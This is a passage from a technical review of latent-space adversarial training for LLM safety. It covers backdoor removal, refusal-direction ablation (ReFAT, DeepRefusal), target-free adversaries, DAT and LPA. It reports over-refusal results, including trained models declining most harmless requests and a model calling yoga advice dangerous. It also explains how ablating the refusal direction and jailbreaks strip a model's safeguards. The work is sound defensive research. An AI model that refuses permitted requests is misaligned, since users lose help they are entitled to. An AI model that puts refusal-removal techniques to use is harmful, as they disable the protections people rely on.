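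For seven of the eight backdoored models, the harmful target was one token, "Sure". This is much easier for a developer to supply than a full harmful reply, and it concentrates the attack on the opening word, which usually determines whether a model complies. Some of the backdoored models' actual harmful replies may not have contained "Sure". The eighth model wrote insecure code when triggered. For this model, Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 target examples from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, which gave them far better information about the backdoor than a developer would usually have.

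The attack success rate with the trigger fell below 10% in all eight cases. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may do worse when the target is far from what the attacker wanted, for instance if a backdoor makes the model insert particular web links but the developer trains against harmful compliance. "Sure" would then be the wrong target, and the search might never find the shift that the trigger causes.

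### LATPC and its calibration step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, proposed a later refinement called LATPC. Chen and colleagues list it with the methods that optimize toward a fixed harmful reply, but its equations contain no harmful reply. The adversary averages the difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, keeps some of its entries, and subtracts the result from the state of a harmful request:

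$$\hat H = H - \lambda\, M \odot \hat D$$

Here $\hat D$ is the average difference, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies $\hat D$ entry by entry. This makes LATPC a refusal-ablation method. Yi and colleagues call the attack "targeted", but they mean that it acts only on selected entries.

The mask keeps the entries whose difference varies least across prompt pairs, because a stable difference is presumably more likely to carry the refusal signal. However, an entry that is always near zero is also stable and contributes nothing. In tests, robustness improved as the mask kept more entries, up to about 80% of them, and then declined.

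LATPC's other addition works after training, while the model is in use. Training against the ablation makes the model suspicious of requests that only sound dangerous. Yi and colleagues fit a linear classifier at each layer to tell those requests from plainly harmless ones. If $W$ and $b$ are its weights and offset, it gives a hidden state $H$ the probability $\sigma(W \cdot H + b)$ of being falsely alarming. When that exceeds a threshold $P_0$, set close to zero, the code moves the state by

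$$\frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - W \cdot H - b}{\|W\|} \cdot \frac{W}{\|W\|}$$

which is the shortest move that brings the probability down to $P_0$. No gradient search is needed.

Yi and colleagues tested the trained models with and without this step. They used an attack that builds a jailbreak template by random search, and they measured over-refusal on 130 harmless requests from OR-Bench.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Trained, no calibration | Trained, with calibration |
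|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 91.8% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 94.3% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Attack success | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Calibration reduced over-refusal on all three models, but each still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as before training. The paper's main results give an over-refusal rate of 26.2% for the calibrated Llama-3 model instead of 36.2%, with no explanation for the difference.

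The effect on attacks is harder to understand. On Mistral, calibration more than doubled the attack success rate, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker safety training and its sensitivity to changes in hidden states. Another possible cause is that the classifier is trained only to separate alarming but harmless requests from ordinary ones, so calibration may also move truly harmful requests toward the harmless side. That would explain the result on Mistral but not on Llama-3, where calibration cut attack success by 54 percentage points. A template found by random search may be so brittle that any shift in the hidden state disrupts it, but the experiments don't test this. Adversarial training alone lowered attack success on Llama-3 by only 24 points, so most of LATPC's protection against this attack on that model came from calibration at run time.

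## What does ablating the refusal feature do in place of a search?

LATPC builds its perturbation from the difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a network represent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma-7B answered a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

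A refusal-ablation adversary removes this direction while the model trains, with no gradient search.

### Estimating the feature and removing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

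This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position. They used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best prevented refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little other effect on the model. Dividing the chosen vector by its length gives a unit direction $\hat r$, and ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

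For a hidden state $h = (5, 2)$ and a direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component along the direction is $5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6$. Subtracting $4.6\,\hat r$ from $h$ leaves $(2.24, -1.68)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. The perturbation is as long as the component it removes, so its length is 4.6 here and would be 1 for a prompt with a component of 1. The developer therefore doesn't set a perturbation budget.

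Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal feature at every layer and token position so that later layers could not write it back into the residual stream.

Yu and colleagues found, however, that activations on harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B do not cluster around zero along the refusal direction, and that zeroing the component noticeably degraded the model in early tests. When they use ablation to attack a finished model, they therefore set the component to its average on harmless prompts.

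Their training method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), omits the reset because, they explain, computing the harmless average slowed training and improved the results little. Their loss function and pseudocode subtract the whole vector $r$ from the hidden state, which differs from outright removal. To compare the three operations, suppose harmful prompts average 4 along $\hat r$ and harmless prompts average 1, so $r$ has length 3.

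| Operation on $h = (5, 2)$ | New state | Component left | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | (2.24, −1.68) | 0 | 4.6 |
| Reset it to the harmless mean | (2.84, −0.88) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Subtract the mean difference $r$ | (3.20, −0.40) | 1.6 | 3 |

Subtracting $r$ moves the average harmful state exactly onto the average harmless one, which could explain why the reset added little. But it moves every harmful prompt's state by the same amount, so their differences along that direction remain.

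The operations also behave differently when applied at many layers. Removing a component that is already zero changes nothing, but subtractions add up because each layer's state includes the previous layer's state. Subtracting a full $r$ at each of 25 layers could push the state far past the harmless average. The equations don't show whether the code corrects for this.

### How ReFAT trains a model

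Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 safe requests from XSTest that sound risky. They recomputed the refusal feature every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because changing the weights also changes the feature.

At each step, the code decides at random, with probability 0.5, whether to ablate the feature for the harmful prompts in the batch. It acts on roughly the last three quarters of the layers, which in Llama-3-8B means layers 8 to 32. With $P_{\text{abl}}$ for the model's probabilities under ablation, the loss is

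$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\text{abl}}(y_r \mid x_r)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_r \mid x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

where $x_r$ is a harmful request, $y_r$ a refusal, $x_u$ a harmless request, $y_u$ a helpful reply, and $p$ is 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse without its usual refusal feature. The second keeps it refusing when nothing is wrong, and the third is the benign term.

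Yu and colleagues give examples of what the trained Llama-3 writes under an ablation attack. When asked for an algorithm to crack passwords, it began with "The not-so-simple question!" and then refused, giving reasons. The untrained model began in a similar tone but went on to list methods. In these examples, ablation still changes how the trained model's reply begins but doesn't prevent the refusal.

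### Do different jailbreaks weaken the same feature?

ReFAT should help against text jailbreaks if they also work by weakening the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues tested whether they do, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a fixed set of human-written jailbreak templates. They applied these attacks to 400 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and kept the prompts that succeeded. For each attack, they computed the average change in the hidden state from the plain request to its jailbroken version.

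In all but the earliest layers, the change pointed away from the refusal feature much more than chance would predict. The baseline for chance replaced the refusal feature with the difference between the averages of two groups, made by splitting the prompts at random. This is good evidence that successful jailbreaks weaken the feature. A comparison with failed jailbreaks would make it stronger, because those might weaken the feature just as much.

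They also reran the jailbreaks while holding the feature at its average value for the original harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks. This experiment is harder to interpret, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga. Restoring the feature might therefore block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

One of their checks counts against that explanation. With the feature held at the same level, Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by another model, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. A model that had started refusing everything would have scored much lower.

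Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, also found that all six jailbreaks they tested weakened the refusal feature, by up to 83%. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix reduced the feature in Qwen-1.8B almost to its level on harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the feature normally attended to the harmful instruction, but they shifted to the suffix when it was present. This is the most detailed account of how a jailbreak weakens the refusal feature, though it covers one suffix on one small model.

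Jailbreaks can do more than weaken this feature. Some GCG prompts still worked on Llama-3 after ReFAT, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made the model respond in Italian or very colloquial English. They had estimated the feature from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied prompts to estimate it.

### Is ablation close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues also claim that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation that a gradient search tries to find. For each harmful request that a model refused, they ranked the refusal feature and 99 random vectors of the same length by how much each lowered the model's preference for refusing over complying. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top.

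Outperforming 99 random vectors is an easy test, for the same reason that Casper and colleagues' random control was a weak comparison. If the vectors have length 1, the best aligned of the 99 would usually extend only about 0.04 along the refusal feature, so the feature itself should easily outperform them if it has any influence on refusal. A perturbation of the same length found by PGD would be a fairer comparison, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. The result also holds best for features from the last few layers, while ReFAT starts ablating at layer 7 or 8.

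The printed formulas also probably contain misprints, which leave some doubt about what the experiment measured. The ranking formula adds the refusal feature to the hidden state instead of subtracting it. The safety score divides the log-probability of refusing by that of complying, and since both are negative, the score falls as refusal becomes more likely. Taken literally, a high rank would mean that adding the feature makes the model refuse more. The evidence is enough to call the refusal feature a damaging direction, but not the most damaging one.

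### DeepRefusal: random layers and tokens

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a variant called DeepRefusal. They choose one direction before training, by Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and keep it fixed. During training, the code decides at random whether to act at each layer and, within a chosen layer, at which token positions:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,(\hat r \cdot h_{l,t})\,\hat r$$

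$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, so on average the code removes the feature at a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. It makes separate random choices for the outputs of the attention module and the multi-layer perceptron, and for the residual stream.

The random gaps let the model recover the feature. If the code removes it at one token in layer 10, an attention head in a later layer can copy it back from another token that still has it, or a later module can recompute it. Xie and colleagues describe this as training the model to rebuild its refusal from a jailbroken state. Ablating the feature at every layer and token prevents this recovery, so the model has to refuse some other way.

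DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after a prefilled answer, which in some examples is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. The method therefore needs harmful text, although the ablation itself does not. The algorithm as printed also ablates the feature on harmless examples, which ReFAT does not do.

Xie and colleagues fixed the direction because recomputing it during training gave unstable results. The recomputed directions often failed to cause refusal when added or to prevent it when removed. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, an ablation attack after training succeeded 0.2% of the time with the fixed direction and 75.8% of the time with directions recomputed as in ReFAT. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' own result, in which ReFAT cut the success rate of such an attack on the same model from 53.3% to 10.4%.

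The comparison may not isolate the effect of recomputing the direction. The recomputed version also failed against 76.2% of prefilling attacks, while training on prefilled answers without ablation had reduced that figure to 3.0%. Something besides the choice of direction may therefore have gone wrong in the run.

A fixed direction has its own weakness, because the model can learn to refuse in a way that the direction no longer captures. After DeepRefusal training, Llama-2-7B withstood every attack that used the original model's direction. When Xie and colleagues estimated a new direction from the trained model and ablated that instead, 36.9% of attacks succeeded.

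### A push away from refusal

Among the four kinds of adversary, refusal ablation lies between the untargeted and targeted designs. Like a targeted adversary, it pushes the model toward a specific behavior, but it doesn't need a written harmful reply to define that behavior. It relies instead on the way a chat model normally complies with requests that look harmless.

Ablating the refusal feature largely avoids the untargeted adversary's problem with gibberish. Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, and tested the largest model in each of five families. No MMLU score changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. The models remained coherent but became compliant, which is the state safety training needs to reproduce.

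One disadvantage of ablation is that it doesn't adapt when the model learns to resist it. PGD follows the loss, so if one perturbation stops working, the next search can find another. Ablation keeps removing the same kind of feature even after this has stopped causing harm. ReFAT partly solves this problem by regularly recomputing the feature, provided that whatever the model now uses to refuse still appears in the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

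The estimate also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused with answered ones, so it can't separate a representation of harm from a decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work that separated the two and found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. An adversary that removes both signals would then be harsher than those jailbreaks, and would train the model to manage without information it would still have in a real attack.

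### Is refusal really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues' results already included some evidence against the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Their weight edit made Llama-2-7B comply with 79.9% of harmful requests without the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than the ablated direction was evidently still causing these models to refuse.

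Later work looked for additional directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradients to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. In every model it found sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Each direction could control refusal, and so could any mixture of them with positive weights. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

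If a model still refuses after ablation, its loss on the refusal is already low, so the outer step has little to correct. The ablation used in ReFAT and DeepRefusal may therefore be a weak adversary for the larger Qwen3 models. Yu et al. and Xie et al. tested their methods only on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, where removing one direction usually suppressed refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of dangerous requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same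 way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply.

Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. This suggests that one direction can be enough for safety training even if refusal as a whole has several.

Coalson and Hong argue that extra directions offer little protection if removing one is enough to make the model comply, which it was in the four models they examined. In their view, ReFAT and DeepRefusal strengthen an existing mechanism when the model needs several independent ones. Their own method works in rounds. Each round uses gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed:

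$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. This method requires a search again, but only once per round instead of once per batch. Repeating the search also addresses the weakness of a fixed direction, because each round targets whatever the model has come to rely on.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to withstand the removal of one refusal direction also protects it against the removal of others. Xie and colleagues attacked the DeepRefusal version of Llama-3-8B with two types of alternative direction, both constructed by the method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Against the original model, one type succeeded 90.6% of the time and the other 46.8%. After training, both rates were 0%. The attacks appear to have removed one direction at a time, so they don't show what would happen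 if an attacker removed several together.

The number of directions may also depend on the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and linked a small number of directions to refusals that repeatedly opened the same way. Training on more varied openings could spread refusal across more directions and make it harder to ablate. If this holds for larger models, CAT's single fixed refusal may be a poor choice for resisting ablation, but nobody has tested that combination.

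### What latent adversarial training does to the feature

Training with a latent adversary might change the refusal feature even if the adversary isn't designed to act on it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, using Casper and colleagues' code and an untargeted adversary that applied perturbations at layer 4. It compared the original chat model, a version trained with perturbed embeddings and a version trained with LAT.

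The researchers expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. To check, they took the difference in hidden states between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 100 pairs. They then applied singular value decomposition to these differences to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. In the LAT model, the first direction accounted for about 54% of the variation and the second for about 20%. The figures were 49% and 5% for the original model, and 44% and 5% for the model trained on perturbed embeddings.

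After LAT, the second direction accounted for much more of the variation, making the pattern more clearly two-dimensional. But the top two directions together accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model, so the researchers concluded that LAT had concentrated refusal, contrary to their expectation. The measure is indirect, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording, and a direction can account for much of the variation without affecting refusal.

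Ablation is a more direct test. The researchers estimated a refusal direction at layer 14 from each model, removed it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the models still refused.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
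| Trained with LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model's direction was the most effective attack on all three models, by margins too large for the choice of prompts to explain. The evidence that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own direction is weaker. With each model attacked using its own direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the original model refused 20.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap. When all three models were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refused most often, though only slightly more often than the model trained on perturbed embeddings. Because only one model was trained by each method, the results may also reflect chance differences between training runs.

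The researchers suggest that the perturbations lead the model to learn a more complete representation of refusal, which yields a better attack vector. They didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the LAT model still depended heavily on a direction that an attacker could estimate and remove.

Targeted LAT seems to leave the same weakness. Yu and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and ablation succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original model. Xie and colleagues measured 91.0% after LAT and 92.5% before. One possible reason is that the adversary's perturbations are limited to length $\epsilon$. If a harmful prompt's component along the refusal direction is longer than that, the adversary can't remove all of it at any one layer, while ablation removes it whatever its length.

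ReFAT and DeepRefusal did much better on this test, but the test uses the attack they train against, which requires access to the hidden states. How well they defend against ordinary jailbreaks depends on how much those jailbreaks rely on the same feature.

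## Can an adversary find varied harmful behavior without a target text?

Refusal ablation prepares a model for jailbreaks that weaken one feature. Chen and colleagues consider both refusal ablation and targeted training too narrow. An adversary that removes the refusal direction, or pushes the model toward a prewritten harmful reply, mostly makes the model comply outright. Real jailbreaks also extract harmful content through role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code or another language. A model that has only learned to recover from outright compliance may not recover once it has begun to write a story or a program.

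Their alternative is the target-free adversary, which searches for many directions at once and needs no written reply.

### A search for large changes

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack (2024) ran a similar search without training the model. He added a vector at an early layer and adjusted it to change the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible. He trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most only made the model reword its refusal. Two produced instructions for a bomb in a fantasy game, and two others produced real advice.

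A large internal change therefore doesn't always produce harmful behavior, but the choice of prompts seems to matter. In a later forum comment, Mack reported that with ten or more prompts, a revised algorithm usually found vectors for the most prominent concept in the data, and that harmful instructions yielded "jailbreak vectors". The model refuses such prompts by default, so one of the largest changes available is to stop refusing, which may explain why an objective that doesn't specify harm can still produce harmful behavior.

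Chen and colleagues search for $K$ vectors together. Each vector $v_k$ has length 1, and the code adds it with strength $\lambda$ to every token's hidden state at an early layer $s$. The adversary then measures how far the state at a later layer $t$ has moved, averaged over a batch $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts:

$$c_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[h_t(x;\, h_s + \lambda v_k) - h_t(x;\, h_s)\big]$$

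The method uses two layers because earlier research suggests that shallow layers mainly represent what a text means, while deeper ones determine the response. Measuring variety at the later layer also makes sense because perpendicular vectors at layer $s$ can still cause nearly the same shift at layer $t$.

Averaging favors vectors that have the same effect on different prompts. If a vector moves two prompts' states by 1 unit each, the average shift has length 1 when the moves are in the same direction, 0.71 when they are perpendicular, and 0 when they are opposite.

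### The nuclear norm

The $K$ average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$. The adversary adjusts its vectors to maximize the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{\|v_k\|_2 = 1} \|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes fitted to them. If all the columns point the same way, only one singular value is above zero. The table compares the nuclear norm of a two-column matrix with its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

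| The two shifts | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60 degrees apart, length 1 | 1.93 | 1.41 |
| Perpendicular, length 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Identical, length 1.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The Frobenius norm depends only on the lengths of the shifts, so an adversary that maximized it could use the same shift twice. The nuclear norm is higher when the shifts differ. But it also rewards strength, so two copies of a strong shift can score higher than two weaker shifts that differ, as the last row shows. Copies need a larger advantage in strength as $K$ grows. With 64 columns of length 1, identical shifts score 8 and perpendicular ones score 64, so the copies would have to be eight times as long to match that score.

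The measure is purely geometric. Exactly opposite shifts score 1.41, the same as duplicates, even though one might make the model comply and the other might make it refuse more firmly. Perpendicular shifts score highest even if a reader would see no difference between the replies.

In the outer step, the model learns to refuse harmful prompts under all $K$ vectors. The benign term also applies a vector while training the model to match its original predictions on harmless prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' benign term uses no perturbation. Perturbing the model on harmless prompts too should stop it from treating the perturbation itself as a reason to refuse.

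### What the search finds

Chen and colleagues traced one inner search with 64 vectors. They counted a reply as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure variety, they grouped replies by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all replies fall into one group. The effective rank, $\|C\|_*^2 / \|C\|_F^2$, estimates how many distinct directions the shifts cover.

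| Inner step | Effective rank | Harmful replies | Entropy among harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random vectors) | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The share of harmful replies rose from 17% to about 70%, with nearly all of the increase in the first two updates. The initial random vectors had the highest effective rank but produced few harmful replies, so a wide spread of hidden-state shifts is not enough by itself to produce many harmful replies. The first update made the shifts stronger but more alike, and later updates restored much of the spread.

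Measured by entropy, the harmful replies were less varied than the number of vectors suggests. On average, the 64 vectors produced about as much variety per prompt as two equally common kinds of reply, which have an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms. The true number of kinds may be higher, because one dominant kind and several rare ones can have the same entropy, and automatic grouping can merge replies that a person would separate.

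The word lists for individual vectors are more encouraging. Some vectors consistently led to code, and others to role-play, foreign languages or direct compliance. But Chen and colleagues don't report the entropy for a targeted or refusal-ablation adversary, so their premise that those adversaries produce less varied behavior is plausible but not directly measured.

### Does variety explain the robustness?

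To find out whether variety is what makes the training work, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways:

- with no latent adversary;
- with one direction optimized toward a fixed harmful reply;
- with the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512;
- with all 512 directions.

The model trained without an adversary fitted the refusal data fastest but was much more vulnerable than the models trained on many directions. Training on the targeted direction helped somewhat. Training on the 64 dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training on all 512, as measured by the StrongREJECT score and by the model's loss on refusals when the researchers added each of the 512 directions in turn. They call this causal evidence that robustness depends on the coverage of behaviors, not the number of directions.

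The comparison with targeted training doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the targeted version used one direction instead of 64 and also optimized the probability of a harmful reply instead of a shift at a later layer. Either difference could explain its weaker result. The targeted version may also be a weaker adversary than the one Sheshadri and colleagues designed, which fits a separate perturbation to every training example. The loss measure also favors the target-free versions, because it tests the models on the same directions those versions trained on.

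Using 64 directions worked as well as using 512, which is better evidence, but this could also happen if the benefit of adding directions levels off. In a separate test that varied $K$ from 16 to 512, most of the improvement came between 16 and 64. Those runs changed the number and variety of directions together, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Training on 64 similar directions would test more directly whether variety matters. If this did much worse than training on 64 dissimilar ones, variety would be the likely reason. The nuclear norm has already pushed all 512 directions apart, so choosing the most dissimilar 64 may add little. Training on a random 64 of the 512 would test this. The experiment included neither version.

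The jailbreak tests give the theory mixed support. As the theory predicts, the target-free method had a large advantage against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. But the older methods already resisted attacks in other languages fairly well, even though, according to the theory, their training had covered only plain compliance.

The search worked best with batches of eight harmful prompts. Larger batches made it harder to find directions that affected every prompt, and the trained models were less robust.

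This reflects a wider limit on the method. Chen and colleagues suspect that the states real jailbreaks produce lie on a curved surface, which straight-line moves can't fully cover, and they suggest using adversaries that adapt to the input. The targeted adversary already adapts to some extent by fitting its perturbation to each prompt. The target-free adversary applies the same 64 vectors to every prompt, so its attacks on a prompt vary but aren't tailored to it.

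### Two other ways to broaden the training

Other researchers have kept a targeted adversary and tried to broaden the training by changing the data. Hu and colleagues generate more varied harmful prompts in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) use no harmful prompts in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*.

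| Method | What the adversary maximizes | What is varied or general |
|---|---|---|
| Target-free training | The nuclear norm of shifts at a later layer | The directions added to each prompt |
| Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) | The log-probability of a harmful reply minus that of a refusal | The prompts paired with each harmful reply |
| Latent Personality Alignment (LPA) | The probability of agreeing with an undesirable self-description | The trait, which may carry over to harmful requests |

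Hu and colleagues observe that a model can withstand an elaborate optimized attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated. A gradient search around a training prompt covers small changes to that prompt's vectors, but the vectors of a reworded prompt may lie far outside the search region.

Hu and colleagues used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, to get different wordings. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they are suited to producing a reply for a given prompt. A diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, including a missing prompt before a given reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they fixed a compliant reply and generated 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. They tried the prompts on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses.

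DAT then perturbs the embeddings of each prompt $x$ to maximize

$$\log p(\tilde y \mid x + \delta) - \log p(y \mid x + \delta)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the harmful reply and $y$ the refusal. The outer step minimizes the same expression, with a benign term to preserve ordinary behavior. The prompts vary, but for each behavior the adversary still pushes toward the same reply. This is why Chen and colleagues count DAT among the narrow methods.

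Experiments on Llama-3-8B suggest that the quality of the prompts matters as well as their number. An inpainting attack, which uses the diffusion model to write jailbreaks, succeeded 54% of the time after training on one prompt per behavior and 22% after training on 16. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, so 16 poor prompts protected the model less than one good prompt did.

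The embedding attack is still necessary because searching the neighborhood of each wording protects against different attacks than covering more wordings does. A model trained on the generated prompts without the embedding attack resisted inpainting, but 88% of best-of-N attacks succeeded against it. These attacks try many random variations of a prompt, scrambling letters inside words and changing capitals and other characters. With the embedding attack, none of them succeeded.

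The inpainting test is easy for DAT because the attack generates its prompts with the same method that produced the training data. The evaluation also has no dedicated test of past-tense rewrites or translations, the failures that motivated the work.

Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using generated prompts. Suppose the loss under attack never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, measured by total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give any set of prompts). The average losses on real and generated prompts then differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. However, they don't measure $\varepsilon$, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

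### Training on personality statements

LPA trains on 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. The statements describe low agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The desired response is always "I do not agree with this statement". The adversary perturbs the hidden states to make the model agree, and the outer step trains the model to disagree despite the perturbation.

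*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, argues that every kind of harm tests how well the training generalizes, because the training mentions no harms. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that these traits share internal structure with harm avoidance, so stabilizing one also stabilizes the other.

On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps brought the attack success rate close to zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B, LPA did about as well as targeted LAT against jailbreaks but worse on direct requests. Mistral-7B, which had much weaker safety training to begin with, improved after only eight steps:

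| Attack on Mistral-7B | Before LPA | After LPA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

AutoPrompt uses gradients to choose trigger words, and TAP has a language model refine a branching set of jailbreaks. After LPA, the plain request worked better than any of the jailbreaks. An attacker could just send the plain request, so the very low success rates for GCG, AutoDAN and AutoPrompt overstate the protection. The trained model may have refused or garbled its answers when a prompt looked unusual, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

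A model trained to disagree might also become more likely to refuse any request. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the LPA version 66% and a version trained with targeted LAT 99%. General reluctance accounts for some of LPA's effect but probably not all of it. The system prompt used in training also gave the model a stock refusal sentence, which could have taught it to refuse. Without that sentence, direct requests succeeded 4% of the time, so it wasn't the main cause.

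Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on irrelevant traits, shuffled answers, and inverted answers, the last of which taught the model to agree that it insults people. Unexpectedly, all of these versions eventually reduced the success rate of direct requests to 5%, but they lost much more general ability. At that success rate, training on negative statements with the correct answers kept at least 19% more of the score on a short version of MMLU than any alternative.

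This counts against a simple version of the personality explanation, since teaching a model to claim bad traits should not make it safer. Some of those models may have stopped giving harmful answers because they could no longer give good answers to anything. The correct statements seem to reduce harmful replies with less damage, but the reason is unclear. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction that LPA strengthens with the refusal direction, which would show whether the model has learned something new about its character or an easier way to refuse.

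## Which layers should be perturbed, and by how much?

Developers must choose which layers to perturb and by how much, whether the adversary is targeted or untargeted. Published settings vary widely, even within a single paper. In the table, ε is the maximum length of a perturbation and λ is a fixed length.

| Method | Model | Layers perturbed | Size | Inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | DeBERTa-v3-large (24 layers) | 3 | Several ε compared | PGD |
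| Untargeted LAT | Llama-2-7B-chat (32 layers) | 4 | Several ε compared | PGD |
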